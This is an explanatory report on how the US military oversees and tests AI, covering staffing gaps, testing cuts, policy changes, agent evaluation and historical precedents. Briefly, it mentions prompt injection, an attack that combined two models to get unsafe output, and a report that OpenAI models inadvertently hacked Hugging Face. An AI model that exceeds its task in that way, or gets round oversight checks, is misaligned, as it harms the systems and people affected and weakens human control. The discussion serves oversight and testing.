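The Pentagon has few staff overseeing AI safety. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the CDAO had filled three of its ten Responsible AI posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's Responsible AI plan were unfinished. The council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said the staff had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI, so other safety work displaced some of the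 meetings.

These findings come from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, or 126 for each of the three employees. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that respondents in four cases said no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and respondents in three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. GAO selected the ten cases, so these proportions don't generalize to all 378, but the answers show that a system can progress far without written safety requirements.

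### Operational testing after the 2025 cuts

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the independent operational testing office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. Its staff, including contractors, fell by about 74 percent, and its budget fell by 80 percent. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still do their own testing, but their testers lack the office's independence.

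In December 2024, the office issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, but the manual is of limited use if too few people are left to apply it.

The office's strongest legal powers also fit frontier models poorly. It can hold up full production of a major weapon, but that power has little effect on a chat service, which isn't manufactured in batches. Under the 2019 law that created the Software Acquisition Pathway, software bought through it does not normally count as a major weapon program, whatever its cost, though the director can still choose to oversee it. The production rule would not have stopped the Pentagon from opening GenAI.mil to 3 million people without an independent report on how well the models performed.

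### What the software pathway asks for

Lugo and Davis compared their hypothetical AI program with a hypothetical program for ordinary software. For each document the buying office had to write and each decision it had to make, they recorded whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on properties that matter for AI.

The rules covered general cybersecurity and dividing a project into small deliveries well, but were weaker on tracking a model's versions, retraining it and dealing with declining performance. If an agency bought a program that recognises ships and a rival navy then repainted its fleet, the program would become less accurate even though nobody had changed its code. An office that followed only the core instructions might not have decided how much decline is acceptable or planned how to collect new images.

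Lugo and Davis list 20 documents that buyers may have to consult, and the AI-specific guidance is in five supplementary ones. The instruction for the acquisition pathway dates from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch of the pathway for AI and changing the standard planning documents, so that the questions about AI would appear in forms that officials already fill in.

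The two programs are hypothetical, so the study shows what the rules contain but not what offices do. An experienced manager may ask about retraining without being told to, but such experience spreads slowly. In April 2026, GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases by the Defense Department and three other agencies, and recommended that the agencies collect the lessons systematically.

### The end of the 2024 memorandum

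President Biden signed National Security Memorandum-25, the main presidential order on AI in national security, in October 2024. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* says the order emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy. A framework published with the memorandum banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions on launching nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to test "high-impact" systems and assess their risks before using them.

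In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. He replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the old memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

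The new order also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for a national security test range. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until the autumn, to submit standard methods for testing AI, though they may classify the results. EPIC objects that agencies get little information on how to protect constitutional rights. The order also defines "AI incident response" as how an agency detects and recovers from a malfunction or an attack, but its public text never uses the term again or gives anyone that duty, though a classified annex may.

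One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects commanders from losing a tool during an operation. But it could also weaken an existing check, because a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault would need the government's approval before correcting it.

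The department's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes speed. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning a model that does not fully do what its users intend. It also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by law, and it lists testing and security approval among the possible obstacles. Its target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release leaves little time to find problems and check the repairs.

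### Directive 3000.09 and the agents it may miss

Directive 3000.09 still requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 2026, and to review it every year. News coverage that autumn did not describe a new version. The department may have changed the rules without announcing it, but the January 2023 version is the latest public text.

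The Pentagon's 2023 update to its policy on autonomous weapons requires people who authorise or operate them to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and weapon safety rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the update an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and noted that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

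The directive's categories are also hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. This counts as semi-autonomous because a person selected the formation. But by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether searching for each tank would make the drones autonomous weapons that needed special review.

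Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on policy. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets on their own, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. The same drone could become an autonomous weapon if a commander stopped requiring an operator to make that decision.

AI agents present a different problem because they may never control a weapon. An agent that searches intelligence, chooses five targets out of five hundred and recommends an order of attack strongly influences who gets killed. If an officer approves each strike, the missile is not autonomous under the directive. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fit in the Pentagon's definitions. Military lawyers can examine the resulting strike, but they may not see which targets the agent left out or why.

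### What Congress has added

Congress has mostly asked for information. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the department to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, so the defense committees may know more about the 2026 revision than the public does. The act for 2025 introduced the regular reports on autonomous weapons and made it U.S. policy that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear weapons. That policy matters more now that the 2024 framework is no longer in force.

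The act for 2026 requires notice of waivers from the directive and goes further on ordinary AI models. It orders the department to form a team by June 2026 to assess and oversee them, and to produce by June 2027 a common way of judging their performance, security and compliance with ethical principles. This could close some of the gaps that Lugo and Davis found. But hundreds of systems will already be in use by the later deadline, and the team depends on the same department that wants to move quickly.

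### Why civilian AI laws stop short

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the European public must still meet the act's rules for that model. Companies that make the most capable models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. An army that uses a version of the same model may benefit from this work, but European regulators will not examine how the army uses it.

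California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer must therefore consider whether criminals could use its model to build a biological weapon, but not what might happen if the Air Force used the model lawfully in a war. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates frontier model developers. The U.S. Constitution prevents states from directly regulating the federal government's operations.

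Three larger proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but none had become law. Even a strict check before release would cover the model but not the databases and weapons that a military user later connects to it.

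### Tests by civilian evaluators and companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models with their makers' voluntary cooperation. It looks mainly for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. These tests are useful to the military, but a model can pass all of them and still confuse a fishing boat with a patrol ship. The 2024 memorandum gave the center's predecessor a leading role in testing new models. Trump's replacement for that memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, and gives the work on test methods to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

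The companies test their models more often than anyone else and publish some of the results, usually for the commercial version. A government version may behave differently. Anthropic, for example, designed Claude Gov to refuse fewer requests that involve classified material. The companies' testing methods are also unfinished. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures in their evaluation programs, which Richard and colleagues take as a sign that developers have not solved the problem of testing their own models.

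Richard's group separates three levels that need evidence: the model, the agent built around it, and the whole system of agents, officers and procedures the agent works in. Companies and civilian evaluators mostly test the model. Prompt injection and faulty memory are agent-level problems, and an overworked officer approving everything is a system-level problem.

### Why agents defeat ordinary tests

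The group's August 2026 study is the most detailed public examination of how militaries might test agents for command and control, the work of directing forces in an operation. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what a tester has to assume about a system for the result to be evidence of how it will behave in the field. They found eight such assumptions, all of which hold less well for agents.

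| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
| A few samples can represent each kind of behavior | Two actions of the same kind can have very different results |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources while it works |
| The connected systems are fixed before use | New tools, databases and partners join later |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | An early difference affects every later step |
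| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events develop |
| Parts that work alone will also work together | Agents exchange free text, and sound partial plans can contradict each other |
| A person can supervise the system | Proposals may arrive faster than an officer can check them |

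The study uses an agent that moves units around a battlefield to illustrate the problem of sampling. In one case, the agent transfers a maintenance unit between two support areas. In another, it takes away the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A conventional test might put both actions in the category "reassign a unit" and include only the harmless one.

Small error rates also compound over long tasks. If an agent got each step right 99 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time. In practice, each step builds on the last, so the steps are not independent and testers cannot rely on this calculation.

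Combining systems adds further risks. In one experiment the study cites, each of two models complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time when researchers attacked it alone. When they used the two together, they got unsafe results 43 percent of the time. The experiment tested a deliberate attack, not military use, but it shows why approving each part separately is not enough.

The researchers replace broad claims such as "this agent is safe for planning operations" with ten narrower ones that testers might support if the methods mature. The ten claims cover the first seven assumptions. The researchers leave human supervision, the safeguard officials promise most often, for later work because it needs experiments with people.

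The study's conclusions come from reasoning about documents, without tests of any agents. Classified programs may already use better methods. The experts were chosen through personal contacts, and many of the new techniques the study recommends come from recent papers that nobody has tried in military conditions. The study therefore supports its account of why existing evidence falls short better than it supports its proposed remedies.

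### An assurance case for an agent at sea

An assurance case consists of a claim that a system is acceptable, evidence for that claim, and an argument connecting the two. One of the study's scenarios shows how the argument can fail. In it, an agent maintains a shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines for a group of warships. The agent combines data from radar, air surveillance, underwater microphones and allies' reports, and requests more data from particular sensors when it detects a gap. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on the current map.

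Suppose a navy claims that this agent "keeps an accurate picture of the surrounding sea". The navy's evidence is 200 simulated watches in which the agent correctly identified 97 percent of the ships. (These numbers and those in the table below are invented.) The navy then has to argue that the agent will perform about as well on a real voyage.

One weakness is that the agent helps decide what data it receives. If testers jam the radar in half the trials to measure the effect, and the agent responds by requesting more underwater data, the testers cannot tell how much of the result comes from the jamming and how much from the extra data. The agent also estimates where the gaps in its data are, so if it wrongly classifies an area as empty, it may never search there.

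The agent's memory causes a second difficulty. On Monday, the agent might detect a faint signal and infer that it comes from a fishing boat. By Thursday, several officers might be using the label "fishing boat" with no way to see that it began as a guess. The agent now behaves differently than it did in the trials, but its software version hasn't changed, so the usual procedure doesn't require a new test.

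The navy could make a more modest case by dividing the broad claim into smaller ones.

| Narrower claim | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can advise on surface ships in one sea area for 72 hours at a time | Trials throughout that area, with storms, jamming and false reports | An enemy will look for conditions that the trials left out |
| Reviewers can detect a bad method behind a correct answer | A log of every request the agent makes, checked step by step | Checking takes time, and an AI used as the checker can be fooled |
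| The agent cannot delete a ship from the map by itself | A separate program blocks the deletion until an officer agrees, and testers try to get around it | Other mistakes are still possible |
| The navy knows how much results normally vary | Fifty runs of the same watch, each starting with the same memory | Long voyages may vary more |
| Officers can distinguish observations from guesses | A source and time attached to every item, and replays with single items removed | A replay repeats the recorded events, not everything that could happen at sea |
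| A correction reaches every copy of an error | Testers plant a false label, correct it and time how long it survives | An officer may act before the correction arrives |

This evidence would justify using the agent as an adviser on surface ships within those limits, but not sending its labels straight to a missile system. The 72-hour limit also makes the agent less useful from one watch to the next, because it requires clearing the agent's memory. As an alternative, the study suggests keeping an unchanged copy of the approved agent, giving it some of the same data and comparing its answers with those of the agent at sea.

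The approval would need an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing it. It should also lapse if a new sensor is added to the network or the agent's answers move outside their normal range. The navy would still have to test with real crews whether a tired officer will notice a mistake during a night watch, because these conditions don't establish that.

### Does review cost lives?

People who want less review argue that delay is dangerous too. If a tool could warn troops of an attack, every month of testing leaves them without it. In his June order, Trump blames "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force similarly said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

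There is some historical support for this. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 armoured vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not begin buying such vehicles in large numbers until 2007, and troops died in weaker ones in the meantime. But the delay happened because headquarters had other priorities for the money, not because of safety testing. Once the purchase became urgent, the Pentagon tested the vehicles while buying them.

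Security approval and contract disputes caused the best-documented delays to frontier models, and shrinking the operational testing office does not shorten either. The 2024 memorandum also seems to have done little to slow chat assistants. It was formally in force until June 2026, and GenAI.mil already had 1.5 million users by then. The memorandum may have slowed riskier systems, but the administration has not published examples.

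Supporters of review reply that troops will not use a tool they do not trust. GAO describes responsible development as necessary for troops to adopt AI "quickly and confidently". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Oliverio that responsible AI should mean the same as "operationally effective AI", because testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do. Examples of troops avoiding tools they did not trust include the warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis and the Army units that went to war without their unreliable Shadow drones.

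These are single cases, and GenAI.mil is a counterexample, since hundreds of thousands of people use it regularly without any published operational test. The difference may be who suffers from a mistake. A captain whose software fails may lose the ship, and so has a strong reason to ask for evidence. An employee who gets a bad summary can usually correct it. But if an agent puts the wrong building on a target list, the people inside suffer the harm, and the officer using the agent may see only that the list was ready sooner. Distrust is least likely to keep an untested tool out of use in this last case.

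## How far can earlier computing predict what happens with advanced AI?

Contractors built SAGE, SAFE and the Patriot's software to order, each for a fairly narrow job, and new versions took years. Agencies get a frontier model as a finished commercial product that can do hundreds of jobs and may have a successor within months. If these differences matter enough, earlier programs are a poor guide to what agencies will do with AI. The record could also be misleading because historians and auditors have written mostly about famous programs, and mostly about American ones.

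### Companies own the technology

In the 1950s, the NSA had to design many of its own code-breaking machines because manufacturers did not want to develop them for one customer. By 2026, AI companies were making code-breaking discoveries themselves and reporting them to the government. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

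The government asked the labs to pause this work, and accounts differ on whether they all did. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. The joint statement did not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, but that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

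The episode suggests that control is divided between the companies and the NSA. The companies chose the research, owned the models and decided to report what they found. The NSA could apparently stop or slow the work by asking, at least on a subject where the companies accepted its authority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to make the decisions. The NSA is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings and require security clearances for sensitive work. The Jerusalem Post could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. In the 1990s, the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and failed.

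VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's scrutiny to a secret regulatory regime. He doesn't name the models, but if he is right, the government has more control over unreleased models than the published rules suggest.

National security agencies have depended on commercial suppliers before. The Pentagon gave up building its own secure operating systems in the 1970s, and the CIA rented its cloud from Amazon. In both cases the agencies got products they could not easily have built, but had little influence over the supplier's design. The Orange Book is therefore a better precedent for frontier models than SAGE, which the Air Force paid for from the beginning. It is still an imperfect precedent, because no manufacturer it covered sold a product that might help customers break the country's ciphers.

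### One model for many jobs

DARPA's robot vehicle could fail while the Navy's FRESH succeeded, because they were separate systems. An agency that buys a frontier model can use the same model to summarise reports, check fuel plans and write code. A single purchase might therefore replace dozens of the programs that make up the historical record.

James Pendergrass made a similar argument for programmed code-breaking computers in 1946. He was right, but every job still needed its own program. An agency that buys a general-purpose machine once still has to adopt it job by job. GenAI.mil, for example, gave staff a model but no connection to their email, so sorting messages remained a separate problem. Earlier computing projects are still useful for comparison if one counts the jobs agencies used the machines for instead of the machines they bought.

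Earlier computing is less useful for predicting how errors spread, because few earlier military systems could repeat one error across as many kinds of work as an advanced AI model could. Suppose that one program misreads one report in 50, and an independent checker misses one error in ten. One report in 500 then gets through misread. If an office uses the same model for both jobs, the model may misread the same reports twice, and the figure could stay close to one in 50.

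### Models that change within months

The Air Force ran SAGE for more than two decades. Steckler says the Pentagon's habits suit weapons that take twenty years to develop, while AI's innovation cycles last weeks.

Reviewers have already dealt with products that changed faster than they could be tested. Windows NT 4.0 received its security rating about three months before its successor went on sale. If a thorough test takes nine months and a company replaces its AI model every four, the tested model will be two versions old when the report comes out. Faster change makes this problem worse, so past experience is a reasonable guide here and may even be too optimistic.

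Rapid improvement makes forecasts about what machines can do less reliable than forecasts about how agencies will adopt them. In the 1980s, DARPA's contractors could not build a vision program for their robot vehicle that worked on every road, however much the managers pressed them. Three decades later, Maven's software could pick out trucks in drone video. Past technical failures are therefore weak evidence about what future models can do. Past delays in budgets, approvals and promotions are better evidence of future delays, because these procedures change much more slowly than the models do.

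### Agents that choose their own steps

The Patriot's computer at Dhahran followed its instructions exactly, but the instructions were wrong for a machine that ran for 100 hours. An AI agent, by contrast, receives a goal and works out the steps itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A buyer would not think to mention such a hack in a requirement, and a tester who checked the agent against the requirement would have no reason to look for it.

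Older systems also surprised their owners. NORAD's staff did not expect a message for testing communication lines to look like a Soviet attack. But they could reproduce the fault by running the same equipment again, and the Patriot's error came from a single number in the program. An AI agent may take different steps each time it attempts a task, and its choices do not come from any one line of code that an engineer could correct.

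The closest precedent for controlling AI agents may be how armies control people. Officers give subordinates goals, limit what each may do alone, and require two people for the most dangerous actions. Engineers can copy some of this by restricting an agent's permissions. But military discipline also relies on subordinates fearing punishment and working slowly enough for someone to notice what they are doing. This is the strongest objection to the analogy, and it suggests that the accident record understates the risk from agents.

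### AI that does the integration

Many earlier programs produced working parts that nobody managed to connect. Carnegie Mellon's researchers, for example, struggled to combine vision software written in different languages. AI models can now translate code and write connecting software, so they might remove the obstacle that stopped Strategic Computing. If they do, that program's history would make AI adoption look harder than it is.

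There is little public evidence of this in military use. The best example is Maven, where Claude sped up target processing by smoothing the operators' workflows, according to Steckler. But Maven was already in use when Palantir added Claude.

Integration also involves more than writing software. The manager of an Army AI project said in 2024 that the Army's data were "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. A model could help by labelling them. But a Navy official said the Navy captured only a tiny percentage of the data its warships produce, and a model could not recover readings that were never saved.

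Even if AI speeds up programming, security approval and organisational changes can still delay adoption. Suppose it takes 24 months to connect a planning agent to a division's records: ten to write the software, six to get security approval, and eight to train the staff and change their procedures. If AI cuts the programming to one month, the project still takes 15 months. Finishing within a year would also require shortening the approval or the training and procedural changes. AI can help with the paperwork for both, but officials still have to accept the risk and officers have to agree on who does what.

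Steckler gives an example of slow change that involved no software. In 2013, the Army began designing a replacement for its fitness test of push-ups, sit-ups and a two-mile run. It tried out a six-event version in 2017 and made it official in 2022. Problems continued, Congress got involved, and the Army introduced a different test in June 2025. The change took twelve years, and better programming would not have made it noticeably faster.

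### Ukraine, China and Israel

Some American delays come from American rules, such as the separate appropriations for research and procurement. Other states don't have to share them.

War removed much of the paperwork involved in adopting new weapons in Ukraine, but not the need for training. Ukraine could cut its approval time for drones to as little as two weeks because they were cheap and plentiful enough for units to throw away the ones that failed. F-16 fighters are more complicated and took much longer. The United States agreed to send them in May 2023, and Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months, with crashes linked to pilot error, before it could fly them consistently.

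The public evidence on China is mainly about purchases. Researchers at Georgetown University examined 343 AI contracts from the Chinese military's 2020 procurement records and estimated in 2021 that it spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Most of the suppliers were young private companies, so China's military also depends on commercial technology. In 2025, Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private company. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the military can run them without having to negotiate over each use the way the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

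A tender does not show that any unit uses the product. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions by themselves, which suggests that training and organisation are obstacles there too. In 2023, the military's procurement department publicly asked for reports of corruption in purchases going back to 2017. Nobody outside China can say how much either problem has slowed the military's adoption of AI.

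Israel's military intelligence built its own targeting tools and quickly put them into use. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that one system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously produced 50 a year. In 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that another, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each person and that a sample check had found roughly 10 percent of the markings wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

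As with Maven, the builders in the Israeli case worked closely with the users, which helped adoption, and the best-known figures measure output instead of accuracy. Microsoft, a foreign supplier, also had some power. In September 2025, it disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

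Ukraine and Israel adopted these systems under the pressure of war, so how quickly they did so may have little to do with their institutions. A fairer comparison would need a peacetime state with different procurement rules and open records. China does not publish enough for this comparison.

### RYAN, the Soviet warning program

The Soviet Union tried to calculate the danger of nuclear war by computer. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described the attempt in a top-secret review in 1990. In the mid-1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a model to compare the two superpowers' military, economic and political strength, and it began running the model in 1979. The model is usually called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

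The model contained 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on factors the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. The United States had a fixed score of 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. About 200 employees entered new data, and the Politburo, the country's top leadership, reportedly received the results every month.

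Such a score depends heavily on the weights. Suppose a model had only two factors, and the Soviet Union scored 90 for missiles and 30 for industry. With equal weights, the total would be 60, which the KGB considered safe. If industry counted five times as much as missiles, the same scores would give a total of (90 + 5 × 30) ÷ 6 = 40, the edge of the danger zone. PFIAB suspected that the method appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

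RYAN was also a program for collecting signs of an attack. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer use East German records to describe its catalogue of 292 indicators, some of which concerned activity in the White House parking lot. Soviet officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they doubted them. The reports alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. The KGB and its East German partners had trouble with the software, and the records do not show how many signs would have counted as a warning. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, privately noted that Soviet plans for using computers might never be carried out.

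A CIA study (1997) judged that the fears underlying the alert were closer to genuine than to propaganda, though some historians have treated the whole alert as a bureaucratic exercise. The model's influence is much less certain. PFIAB found no evidence tying it to military plans. In May 1983, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that he did not think the United States would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Monthly reports continued until at least April 1989, long after relations with Washington had improved.

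RYAN had keen sponsors, a large staff and regular readers, so by most measures the KGB adopted it. But it lacked separate evidence that could contradict the computer, which had protected the Americans during NORAD's false alarms. Both the model and the list of indicators assumed that the United States might attack if it became strong enough. East German officers had doubts but mostly followed orders. Outside review of warning systems was evidently weak in both countries, and considerably weaker in the Soviet Union.

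### Three forecasts and their results

Past predictions about military computing can also be compared with what happened.

| Forecast | Promise | Result at the deadline or end | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | A robot scout, a pilot's assistant and naval planning systems | Two useful naval systems | A robot car crossed 212 km of desert in 2005 |
| National Security Commission on AI, 2021 | Defense and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | GenAI.mil opened in the last month of the year | About half a million near-daily users by September 2026 |
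| Replicator, 2023 | Thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months | Hundreds | Thousands more on order, exact number secret |

Strategic Computing's planners often predicted the right developments but got the dates wrong. A self-driving car won a DARPA race in 2005, 22 years after the plan, and its task was still easier than the planned scout vehicle's because the organisers supplied the route as a list of coordinates.

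Congress set up the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, who had started Project Maven, was his deputy. The commission's goal was an "AI-ready" military, in which troops would have basic digital skills and the software and infrastructure to use AI throughout their training and operations. The goal had no number attached, so officials could argue indefinitely about whether it had been met. On a strict reading the Pentagon missed it, since only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI in January 2025. The commission had published its report 20 months before ChatGPT appeared, and in 2026 chat assistants did more to spread AI through the department than any earlier tool had.

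Replicator's promise was much more precise. On 28 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field cheap autonomous systems "at scale of multiple thousands, in multiple domains" (Greenwalt, *DOD's Replicator Program*, 2023). Two years later, several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that troops had received hundreds of the systems. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official for the same estimate.

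The program's defenders also count drones on contract. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that the former director, T.S. Allen, pointed to thousands more of these. MeriTalk described the same total as major progress. But Hicks had promised to field the drones, not just buy them. Outsiders cannot check the count because the exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

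The choice of drone helps explain the shortfall. Steckler reports that most of the drones delivered were Switchblades, which cost roughly $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. At those prices, 3,000 Switchblades would cost about $300 million, and 3,000 of the cheaper drones less than $3 million. *Move Fast and Scale*, a later insiders' history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, presents the initiative as a source of lessons for reform.

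None of the three forecasts came true in full and on time. However, all three came from people who wanted money or support for a program, which gave them a reason to promise early dates. Their record is a good reason to discount official deadlines, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts from people without that incentive.

### Why famous cases mislead

Lists of cases drawn from hearings and news stories tend to miss programs like the LUCAS attack drone. LUCAS went from contract to combat in under a year, and its manufacturer may have as few as fifteen employees. Replicator is much better known because a senior official announced it with a public deadline.

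Missing records can make a failure rate look much higher or lower than it is. Suppose researchers have good records on 20 programs, 14 of which failed, so the failure rate appears to be 70 percent. If half of all failures leave good records but only one success in ten does, there would have been 28 failures and 60 successes in total. The true failure rate would then be 28 out of 88, or about 32 percent.

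| Share of failures on record | Share of successes on record | Estimated failures | Estimated successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 28 | 12 | 70% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 28 | 24 | 54% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 28 | 60 | 32% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 | 140 | 12 | 92% |

The last row could describe an intelligence agency that classifies its failures and publicises its successes. The estimate cannot be corrected because nobody knows the real shares. Even if the 20 programs were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 46 to 88 percent.

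The estimated 85 percent failure rate for DARPA's projects and the 84 percent transition rate for the Pentagon's prototypes are hard to compare because they cover different projects and define success differently.

A single case is better evidence of how something can happen than of how often it does. The FBI's Sentinel, for example, shows that an agency can rescue a failing program by taking it over and testing small pieces with users. Comparisons between similar projects are even better evidence. The Army's own intelligence system and Maven served the same kind of analysts within a few years of each other, which makes it easier to see what close contact with users contributed.

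Auditors could draw a better sample for AI. GAO chose which ten of the Pentagon's 378 listed uses of AI to examine, but an auditor could pick 50 at random and check a year later which were still in use. That would give a failure rate for a known group of systems, including routine ones that never come up at a hearing.
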